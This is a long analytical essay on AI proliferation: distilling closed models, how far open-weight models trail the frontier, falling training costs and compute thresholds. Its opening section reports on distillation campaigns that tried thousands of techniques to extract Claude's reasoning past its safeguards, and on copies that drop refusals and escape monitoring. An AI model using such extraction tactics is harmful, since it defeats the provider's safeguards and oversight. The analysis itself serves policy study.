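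These defences have had some effect. Anthropic says that Z.AI tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, found that Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and gave up. Another developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning, and the vast majority failed.

Some of the techniques worked, though, and the developer used those for a larger campaign. If each technique had only one chance in 1,000 of working, a developer who tried 12,000 would expect about a dozen successes and would need only one. The provider can block a working technique once it notices it, so the outcome depends on how much data the developer collects before then. Z.AI's staff moved on to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. One company's defences do little to prevent distillation if a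 nearly equal model is available elsewhere.

Providers could best protect a model from distillation by not selling it widely, because copiers need its answers to train on. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected customers. But a company that withholds its best model gives up revenue it needs to pay for the next one. Because it is hard to sell a model widely and also protect it from copying, blocking is better at delaying distillation and lowering its quality than at preventing it.

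Filtering dangerous requests may not prevent dangerous abilities from spreading either. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. This seems to conflict with the 2023 imitation study, in which student models improved only on tasks that their training data covered well. The difference may be that the earlier students had to learn facts, while the later ones learned a general way of reasoning that they could apply to facts already in their base models. Anthropic hasn't published enough detail about the experiment for outsiders to judge.

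It also says that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy, but Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation models picked up some of ChatGPT's tendency to decline toxic requests. A copy can learn refusals if they are in its training data, but its developer can leave them out. Distillation can't copy the monitoring that Anthropic runs around Claude.

### Passing the teacher

Training a student model only to imitate its teacher does not reward it for surpassing the teacher, because the loss is lowest when the two behave alike, mistakes included. But a developer can get a somewhat better student by selecting which of the teacher's answers it trains on. If the teacher solves a problem in 60 per cent of its attempts and the student trains only on the correct ones, the student may end up solving the problem more than 60 per cent of the time.

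The developer can sometimes improve on a teacher's single attempts without an answer key. In *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's score on competition problems rose from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common answer from a group of attempts. A student trained on these majority answers could learn from better answers than the teacher usually gives. It could also learn programming from one teacher and mathematics from another. Neither method helps much with a problem that every available teacher always gets wrong.

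Reinforcement learning can take a model further than distillation because it rewards correct results rather than resemblance to a teacher, but it needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Distillation can get a model to that point. If copying a teacher raises a student's success rate on a problem from one in 1,000 to one in ten, its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rises from under 2 per cent to 81 per cent, and the student can then improve without the teacher.

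This combination is the best reason to think that a follower could overtake the leader. K3 may be an example, at least on some tasks, if Moonshot did distill Opus. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, including programming. Axios reports that in blind tests of front-end coding (the visible part of websites and apps), developers preferred K3 to every leading American model. Overall, K3 still ranked below Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by most accounts.

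After distillation, though, the follower needs its own training problems, software and chips for reinforcement learning, and the frontier companies have more of all three. Epoch AI argues that copying can only help a developer catch up, and that overtaking richer competitors requires innovating faster than they do. Catching up does make overtaking easier, because the developer can spend its own research budget on something new. A developer with a strong model to copy and as much computing power as the frontier companies would be a serious rival, but any lead it gained would come from the computing power and new research.

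If the leading closed companies stopped training better models, followers could keep distilling the existing ones and would probably catch up within a year or so, since the lag is already short. After that, they would have to make their own discoveries, with less computing power than the companies that had stopped. Progress would probably be slower, but it would continue, and the followers would eventually take the lead.

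As long as the frontier keeps advancing, each new closed model sold to the public gives competitors a better model to distill. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its requests to it.

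## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Distillation helps other developers catch up with a new closed model, but they still need time. The *lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. The argument that control is lost depends on a short lag, because its second premise is that models close to the frontier are public or soon will be.

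### Measuring the lag

Take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract the dates:

lag = release date of the open weights − release date of the first closed model to reach that score

Epoch AI scores models on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. A single benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they answer nearly everything on it correctly. In Epoch AI's table, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, scores 151.60. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores slightly lower, at 150.00. The first closed model to pass K2.6's level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which scores 153.45. The lag is therefore 153 days, or about five months.

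The gap in points can grow while the lag in time hardly changes. When K2.6 came out, OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 6.1 points ahead of it. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. K2.6's lag hardly changed because it depends on when closed models passed K2.6's level, not on how much they have improved since.

A small gain in points can also take months off the lag. Z.AI published GLM-5.1, which scored 149.94, thirteen days before K2.6 came out. GPT-5 had reached that level 243 days before GLM-5.1. K2.6 scored only 1.7 points higher than GLM-5.1, but its lag was 90 days shorter because the frontier had barely moved between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A single model's lag is therefore sensitive to small changes in its score. In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index, which moved scores by about a point on average, according to Bogaart,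 Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A change of that size can sometimes shift a lag by three months.

The lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier is improving. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A model 8 points behind is 16 months behind at the slower rate but 7 months behind at the faster one. The lag in months can therefore shrink when the leaders speed up, even if followers get no closer in points.

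### From a year to a few months

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about a year. In October 2025 it estimated an average lag of three months, or about 7 points. Its latest general estimate, from May 2026, is four months and 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

The October average covers January 2023 to October 2025, which includes the period that the older estimate described. Much of the difference between a year and three months must therefore come from the new index and method rather than from a fall in the lag. The later rise from three months to four may be noise, since 7 points is still within the new interval.

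Epoch AI is also generous about what counts as a match. Index scores are uncertain, so it recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. If the error on the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 2 points, the open-weight model could be 3.3 points behind and still count as level. When Epoch AI requires the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the average lag rises from four months to six. The stricter figure fits the gap in points better, because the frontier takes about seven months to rise by 8 points. Under the generous rule, noisier benchmark results also make the lag look shorter.

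### Kimi K3 and after

According to The Wire China, Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to win in front-end coding, and it did so within a day of its announcement on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

The frontier's lead over open-weight models seemed to have shrunk but not disappeared. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs models through a common set of tests, gave K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also found that K3 scored higher than K2.6 while writing 21 per cent fewer tokens, so the improvement didn't come simply from longer answers. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought K3 had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

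The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed, arguing in *On Kimi K3* that the model does better on benchmarks than in practical use and that its preliminary, unofficial ECI score lies exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. If he is right, K3 was about as good as one should have expected from a Chinese model of its size.

K3 also fell quickly in the rankings once newer closed models appeared. Lambert reported it in second place on Vals AI's index of practical tasks. By September it was tenth on the second version of that index, with Claude Opus 5 first, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

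Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its work on the subject with dates, has no general estimate newer than the one from May. The best later figures are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which applies the simple definition of lag to another scale, Artificial Analysis's Progress Index.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Closed model it matched | Lag at release |
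|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | GPT-4o | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | o1-preview | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |

(The closed models in the first three rows follow from counting back the days.)

After an open-weight model is released, its lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one. K3's lag grew from 95 days at release to 194 the day before K3.1 Pro came out, and K3.1 Pro's had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December. If K3 was the best open-weight model until K3.1 Pro replaced it, the lag over that period averaged nearly five months. That is between Epoch AI's two figures for the spring, so K3 and its successor don't seem to have changed the lag much.

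In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended a straight line through the lags on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and projected that open-weight models would catch up with closed ones on 3 December 2026. The lag did not close by that date. Dborin had doubted that it would, because when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months.

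Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, found that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. Mozilla used data from METR, a research organisation that rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of human work. Mozilla calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. The 4.4-month lag agrees well with other estimates, but two fitted growth rates are a weak basis for predicting which will lead.

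### Public and private tests

A developer can train a model on problems that resemble a public benchmark, or on the benchmark's own questions if nobody has removed them from the training text. Developers of closed models do this too, but Epoch AI points to evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't see. It thinks open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to the public benchmarks.

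A comparison of 17 benchmarks, made before K3 came out, estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It divided each benchmark's score range into steps, usually of 5 percentage points, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each step. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. If the private results are sound, the public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two.

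The private results may somewhat exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through an outside hosting company that promises not to store data. Bugs in the host's setup can make a model perform worse than it should, and the tester may not notice. Some of the private benchmarks also weren't fully private, and the clearest leaks favoured closed models. Finally, the private and public benchmarks covered different subjects. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, for example, so differences in subject may explain part of the apparent effect of secrecy.

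Still, other unusual tests give similar results. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a benchmark about assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. In *The Epoch Brief* in October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described a trial of six models on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. No model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The best closed models did fairly well on clearly defined jobs like coding and data analysis, but the open-weight models struggled even with those. NIST's estimate that DeepSeek's V4 was eight months behind also relied partly on unpublished tests.

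K3 is the best counterexample. Artificial Analysis tested it on AA-Briefcase, a private set of office tasks that require a model to work through thousands of files and produce documents such as spreadsheets. K3 (1543) came second to Fable 5 (1574). On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Fable 5 would win about 54 per cent of direct comparisons. K3 was slow, at nearly an hour per task, but a model that had merely memorised public benchmarks could not have scored this well.

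### Are open-weight models catching up faster?

The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and then grew. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They divided the history of language models into three periods, chose tests typical of each, and measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each period. The latest period is the era of agents, models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks.

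| Period | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | R1, May 2025 update | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents, with a different start | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

(The 17 months count from GPT-3.5 Turbo's release in March 2023.)

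Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each period. Three periods are little evidence for such a trend, and the last halving depends on starting the third period with Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own tests, but they chose Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable. If the third period starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the time falls by less than a third.

Matching the first model of a period is also easier than matching the frontier. While Moonshot was catching up with Opus 4.5, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days in the third period, while frontier releases were 120 days apart in the second. The time needed to match a period's first model can therefore fall by half without any reduction in the newest model's lead.

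The choice of test matters at least as much as the choice of model. By Raschka's count, R1 trailed the closed frontier by 130 days. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests, the original R1 scored 12 points below the closed model, and only its May update closed the gap. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that even after 11 months, no open-weight model had matched OpenAI's first reasoning models on WeirdML, a set of strange machine-learning problems that require careful thought about the data. Each result is correct for its own tests, so saying that open-weight models are "four months behind" means little without specifying the tasks.

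### What scores and release dates miss

Lags measured from release dates leave out the time that closed companies keep a finished model to themselves. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, it existed for 114 days before the company released Fable 5. Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after that release, which would be 289 days after Mythos finished training. Amazon must also have had Ergo for some time before publishing it, so the gap between the finished models was smaller than 289 days. Some of the strongest closed models never go on general sale, so they have no public release date from which to measure a lag.

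Short tests probably also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. A benchmark question may take a model a few minutes, while a real project can go wrong at any of a hundred steps. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of about four months on short hacking tasks but about seven on long simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

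Suppose an open-weight model gets each step of a task right 98 per cent of the time and a closed one 99.5 per cent. The two are almost impossible to tell apart on a single step, but on a 100-step task with no chance to correct mistakes, the open-weight model would succeed 13 per cent of the time and the closed one 61 per cent.

Distillation narrows the gap between open-weight models and the frontier, and it may narrow the gap on benchmarks even more. Benchmarks favour problems with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to collect as training data for a student model. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind than their scores suggest in skills that nobody thought to copy.

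Most of these biases make the lag look shorter than it is. Cloutier and colleagues admit that they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, even though K3 beat it on their own combined score. The published figures also describe the best open-weight model regardless of the hardware it needs, and the lag is longer for models small enough to fit on one server.

### Following and leading

Even the longer estimates of the lag for recent models are under a year, which is good support for the second premise. Within a year, an open-weight model will probably be able to do whatever the best closed model on general sale can do now, as long as someone keeps publishing open-weight models.

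Claude Fable 5.2, for example, came out on 9 November 2026 and set a record of 174 on the ECI, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If open-weight models take 64 to 175 days to match it, the range from K3.1 Pro to Ergo, they will catch up between mid-January and early May 2027. If they take eight to ten months, the private-test figure, they will catch up between July and September. It may take longer, because past lags only cover levels that open-weight models have already reached, and Fable 5.2's score was above the earlier trend.

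The lag is much weaker evidence that nobody can control the frontier. A steady gap doesn't show whether open-weight developers are moving as fast as they can or could go faster. They also have help that the leaders lack: they know that a new ability is possible, can see roughly how it behaves, and can train on the leading model's answers.

No follower has yet taken the overall lead on the ECI. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to at least the start of 2026, every model at the frontier of its index came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. The later record holders, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, are also American and closed. K3's first place in front-end coding shows that a follower can lead in one skill. K3 also beat Fable 5 on a combined score, but that score covers only four tests, all for agents.

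The lag doesn't prove that the companies trailing the frontier are unable to lead. A company that can copy most of a discovery within months has little reason to pay for the search, even if it has the money and the chips. It would lag as far behind as a company that had neither.

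## The falling cost of reaching a fixed capability

The compute needed to reach any given AI capability keeps falling, so a company that can't afford to match today's best models may be able to build an equally good one in a few years. This trend is the best argument for the claim that control is already lost. Even if only a few companies have the computing power to lead, people who hold this view can expect universities, then small firms, and eventually individuals with good computers to be able to match whatever those companies achieve. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* makes a similar point about prices: if recent trends hold, any AI capability that exists today "will soon be available for very cheap".

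*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to label 93 per cent of a standard set of photographs correctly cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because computation became cheaper and because researchers found methods that needed less computation to reach the same capability, which is known as an improvement in algorithmic efficiency.

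### Why the leader can stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues describe the result with a simple model in which performance rises with the money a developer spends on training compute. As chips and methods improve each year, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it (the *access effect*). Every developer, from the poorest to the richest, also gets more performance for the same money (the *performance effect*).

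Suppose a laboratory can use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a training run, a company 10²⁴ and a small team 10²². Those runs would cost about $700 million, $1.4 million and $14,000, at $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak. If better methods cut the compute needed for any ability sixfold each year, and all three developers have them, the company can match the laboratory's present model in three and a half years and the small team in six.

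But the laboratory can use the better methods too. By the time the company catches up with the old model, the laboratory can use its unchanged budget to train one that would take 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods. The gain in efficiency multiplies both developers' effective compute by the same factor, so the laboratory still has 500 times as much as the company.

Leading developers also raise their budgets. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and that training GPT-4 cost up to $100 million in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Leading developers also keep some of their best methods secret, although some, such as DeepSeek, publish many of theirs.

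The leader loses this advantage when there is little left to improve. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then extra compute has barely improved the leaders' accuracy while everyone else has caught up. Some dangerous abilities may be like this. Once a poisoner can get all the information he needs from one model, a better model doesn't help him much.

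Falling costs weaken control of releases because they increase the number of organisations that could publish a model with a given capability, but they don't by themselves end control of the frontier.

### Threefold or sixtyfold

How soon this happens depends on the yearly gain in efficiency, and researchers disagree about it by a factor of twenty.

The best-known figure, about threefold, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others that covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

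loss = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as in the 6ND rule, and the other letters are constants. The researchers assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token more effective every year, and estimated by how much. For example, if each parameter became worth 1.6 times as much in a year and each token 1.7 times, a developer could reach the same loss with 2.7 times less compute. They estimated that the required compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is also a reduction of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to three.

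This calculation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that correcting this assumption could change the estimate greatly. The data also stop before reasoning models appeared, and the calculation leaves out post-training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about sixfold. They used a combined score from many benchmarks and a different formula:

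capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Among the best models, b was rising by 0.297 a year. At these values, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

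The weak point is k, which is estimated from twelve Llama models across three generations. The first two generations imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Llama 3.1 seemed to benefit less from extra compute, so the formula attributes more of the progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is from no gain to fiftyfold.

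The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Scher tracked the smallest amount of training compute anyone had used to reach it, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the scores he trusted most was about 60-fold. He guessed that the fall over the following year would be 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance of being between 2-fold and 200-fold.

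As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed would fall about 40-fold in a year.

Comparing individual models can also give absurd results. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 244-million-fold in a year. OpenAI was probably more efficient than xAI to begin with. One of Scher's scores implied a 30,000-fold fall in a year. A critic suspected that a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, accounted for his results, but when Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell only to 44.

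A better objection is that newer models save on training costs partly by reasoning for longer when they answer. The smaller Qwen model cost more to use than the larger one because it wrote many more tokens. Scher replied that inference is still cheap compared with what a serious criminal can spend, citing an experiment in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. His reply is persuasive for an attack that takes a few attempts, but less persuasive for one that needs thousands of long runs.

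The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, because they wanted to know how much more a developer can do with its own compute as methods improve. Scher included distilled models, because he wanted to know how soon others can match a level the leader has already reached. A follower will use whatever help is available, so Scher's is the better measure for the claim that every capability spreads, even if his numbers are too high.

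### How long a fixed ability stays expensive

If an ability takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, it comes within a budget of 10²⁴ after

years = ln(500) ÷ ln(g)

because 5 × 10²⁶ is 500 times 10²⁴.

| Yearly gain (g) | Where it comes from | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The 2024 estimate | 5.7 | 9.8 |
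| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 16 | Scher's median | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 60 | Scher's weighted average | 1.5 | 2.6 |

(The fourth column uses 50,000 in place of 500.)

Although the estimates of g differ twentyfold, the waits they imply differ less than fourfold. Even at the slowest of these rates, an ability that costs $700 million today would cost $1.4 million in under six years. A developer with a fixed dollar budget would reach it sooner, because chips improve too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in hardware performance per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year, which would shorten the wait at the slowest rate to about 4.6 years.

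Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. At twofold, the company would wait nine years. All these figures depend on a trend measured over a few years continuing until the compute needed has fallen 500-fold, and those in the last column depend on it continuing through a further 100-fold fall. There may be a limit to how far the compute can fall, because a model trained on very little text sees few facts, and small models already do badly on questions that need a lot of knowledge.

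### Savings that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains by training small models with and without various improvements, such as newer ways of adjusting the weights. Each improvement they tested cut the compute needed by less than half, and all together cut it by less than nine-tenths. Even with generous allowances for things they hadn't tested, they estimated a total gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, whereas the 2024 paper had implied 22,000-fold for the same period.

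Most of the missing gain seems to come from replacing LSTMs with transformers. Most language models were LSTMs until 2017, and processed text one token at a time. Today's models are based on the transformer, which can process a whole passage at once during training. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to the much larger models of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. They attributed nearly nine-tenths of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data.

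Measured efficiency gains depend partly on the baseline, which weakens the prediction that every capability soon becomes cheap. As developers train larger transformers, the advantage over an LSTM of equal ability grows, so a researcher who uses LSTMs as the baseline will record rapid progress even though the compute needed to train a transformer to a fixed standard hasn't changed. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to gain 63 per cent a year in efficiency against LSTMs and nothing against ordinary transformers. Some of the measured threefold gain may therefore not help a company waiting for today's frontier capabilities to become affordable.

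It is uncertain how much help is left. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an earlier version of these results, with a total gain of 6,930-fold, and puts the part that doesn't depend on scale at about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, the company would wait about 70 years. That estimate must leave something out, because the two Qwen models, both transformers, showed a tenfold saving in months. The experiments were also very small. Epoch AI notes that they used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and that the conclusions extend to five orders of magnitude more compute.

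The experiments mostly left out improvements in data. Developers now filter their training text heavily and have other models write some of it. Epoch AI thinks better data accounts for much of the recent gain, and gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. The 3 per cent doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher, but a follower doesn't have to train the teacher. These methods work best for reproducing existing abilities with less compute, which is what the argument depends on.

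### Frontier performance on a gaming card

People don't have to train a model to use it, so the cost of running one matters as well. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one high-end gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run open-weight models that matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost under $2,500 at the time. Epoch AI warned that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer.

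The lag may have grown since then. At a 2026 conference, the engineer Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as good as Z.AI's GLM-5.2 would run on the same card by late 2027 (AI Engineer, 2026). GLM-5.2 took six months to match GPT-5.2 on agent tasks, so the card would be about two years behind the closed frontier. Osman called his forecast conservative, though, and it is only one practitioner's guess.

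Using a model through a paid service is cheaper still for anyone who doesn't need privacy. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score this way fell about five- to tenfold a year. The estimate accounts for the number of tokens a model writes, so it already includes the added cost of longer reasoning.

A gaming card can't train the models it runs, so the figure of 6 to 12 months measures how fast published abilities reach the public, not how long it will be until anyone can make such a model at home.

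### What happens to a fixed limit

A government might try to keep a dangerous ability out of reach by banning training runs above a certain size. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and the ability takes 5 × 10²⁶, the ban works at first. The table shows how many years pass before a developer can reach the same ability legally. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes the same point with chips: if the compute needed falls threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024, so inspectors would have to watch many more sites.

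To keep an ability out of reach, regulators would have to lower the limit on training compute each year by as much as efficiency improves. If the ability takes just over 10²⁴ FLOP when the ban begins and efficiency triples each year, the limit after three years would have to be 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, which a server with eight H100s can perform in four and a half months. That limit would outlaw training even the smallest LLaMA model of 2023. If efficiency improved 16-fold each year, the limit would have to be 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about a week. Inspectors can find a large data centre from its power supply and chip purchases, but they can't easily find one chip in an office. Long before the limit fell that far, it would also forbid a great deal of harmless research.

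Compute thresholds that only require reporting or safety tests have the opposite problem. Epoch AI expects a fixed threshold to cover more and more models as training runs grow, so regulators will have to handle more models or raise the threshold. Raising it makes sense if the purpose is to examine the newest and most capable models, but not if the purpose is to keep a particular ability rare, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

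A ban on large training runs might also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. If the best new methods help only at large scale, developers who can't train large models will benefit less from them and may not even discover them. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. If a ban reduced the yearly gain from sixfold to twofold, the 500-fold fall would take nine years instead of three and a half. The measured rates may not hold under a ban, since all of them come from a period in which developers were using ever more compute.

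No one knows how large the effect would be. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Researchers can keep improving data under a ban, with help from existing models. If AI systems take over much of the research, efficiency could improve faster than it does now.

Governments could also restrict the research itself. Pilz and colleagues mention moratoria on specific research areas as a last resort, and in November 2025 MIRI published a draft treaty that would restrict some AI research as well as large training runs. This approach addresses the cause of the erosion, but it has serious drawbacks. The methods that make a dangerous model cheaper also make a hospital's model cheaper, and much of the work is ordinary programming and mathematics that people can do anywhere. Regulators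 would also struggle to know what to forbid because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, an invention that matters greatly at large scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment.

Stopping publication would be less drastic than stopping research, and the leading companies already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons. Pilz and colleagues think those methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs. A government could try to prevent that too, but it would have to control where several thousand engineers work.

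## How far the frontier still depends on scarce computing power

A government has a better chance of controlling where chips go than where engineers work. Controlling chips would give it some control over the frontier, as long as the newest abilities still take far more computing power than most developers can get.

### The largest training runs

The largest training run with a published estimate produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 28,000 American homes use in a year.

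The largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or 25 times less, ChinaTalk (2026) reported in October from Epoch AI's data. No Chinese model released by then had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, so the comparison also roughly shows how far open-weight developers trail in training compute. The largest Chinese training runs used about as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the world's largest data centre in December 2025 could have done more than 20 runs of that size every month.

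These figures are uncertain because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose their training compute. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of some Claude models from their benchmark scores, and it labels its figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as speculative. Newer closed models may have used more compute than Grok 4 without anyone outside their developers knowing.

### Most of the computing goes on experiments

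Before a developer commits to a run of this size, it tries ideas on small models to find out what works, generates training data, and trains some models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much three companies spent on this work.

| Company | Period | Spending on research and training compute | Share that went on final runs of released models |
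|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The two Chinese totals come from the companies' filings for their Hong Kong stock market listings. The shares in the last column are estimates, and MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 per cent. The figures also measure spending rather than computation. Chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably make up a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending.

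If nine-tenths of the money goes on finding out what works, a follower who learns the answer from the leader can skip most of the cost, which could support the claim that control is lost. Denain and Wu tested this by asking whether followers spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax may have done so, but Z.AI spent seven-eighths of its money on other things, much as OpenAI did. Three companies are too few to settle the question, though Z.AI's budget suggests that it still had to run its own experiments despite copying.

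Developers also have to pay for research, so fewer can afford to compete at the frontier than the price of a single training run suggests. MiniMax and Z.AI together spent $357 million on research and training compute in the periods above, less than the cost of Grok 4's final run. A developer that made a $490 million final run every year, and spent the same share of its budget on final runs as OpenAI, would need about $5 billion a year.

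### Running a very large model

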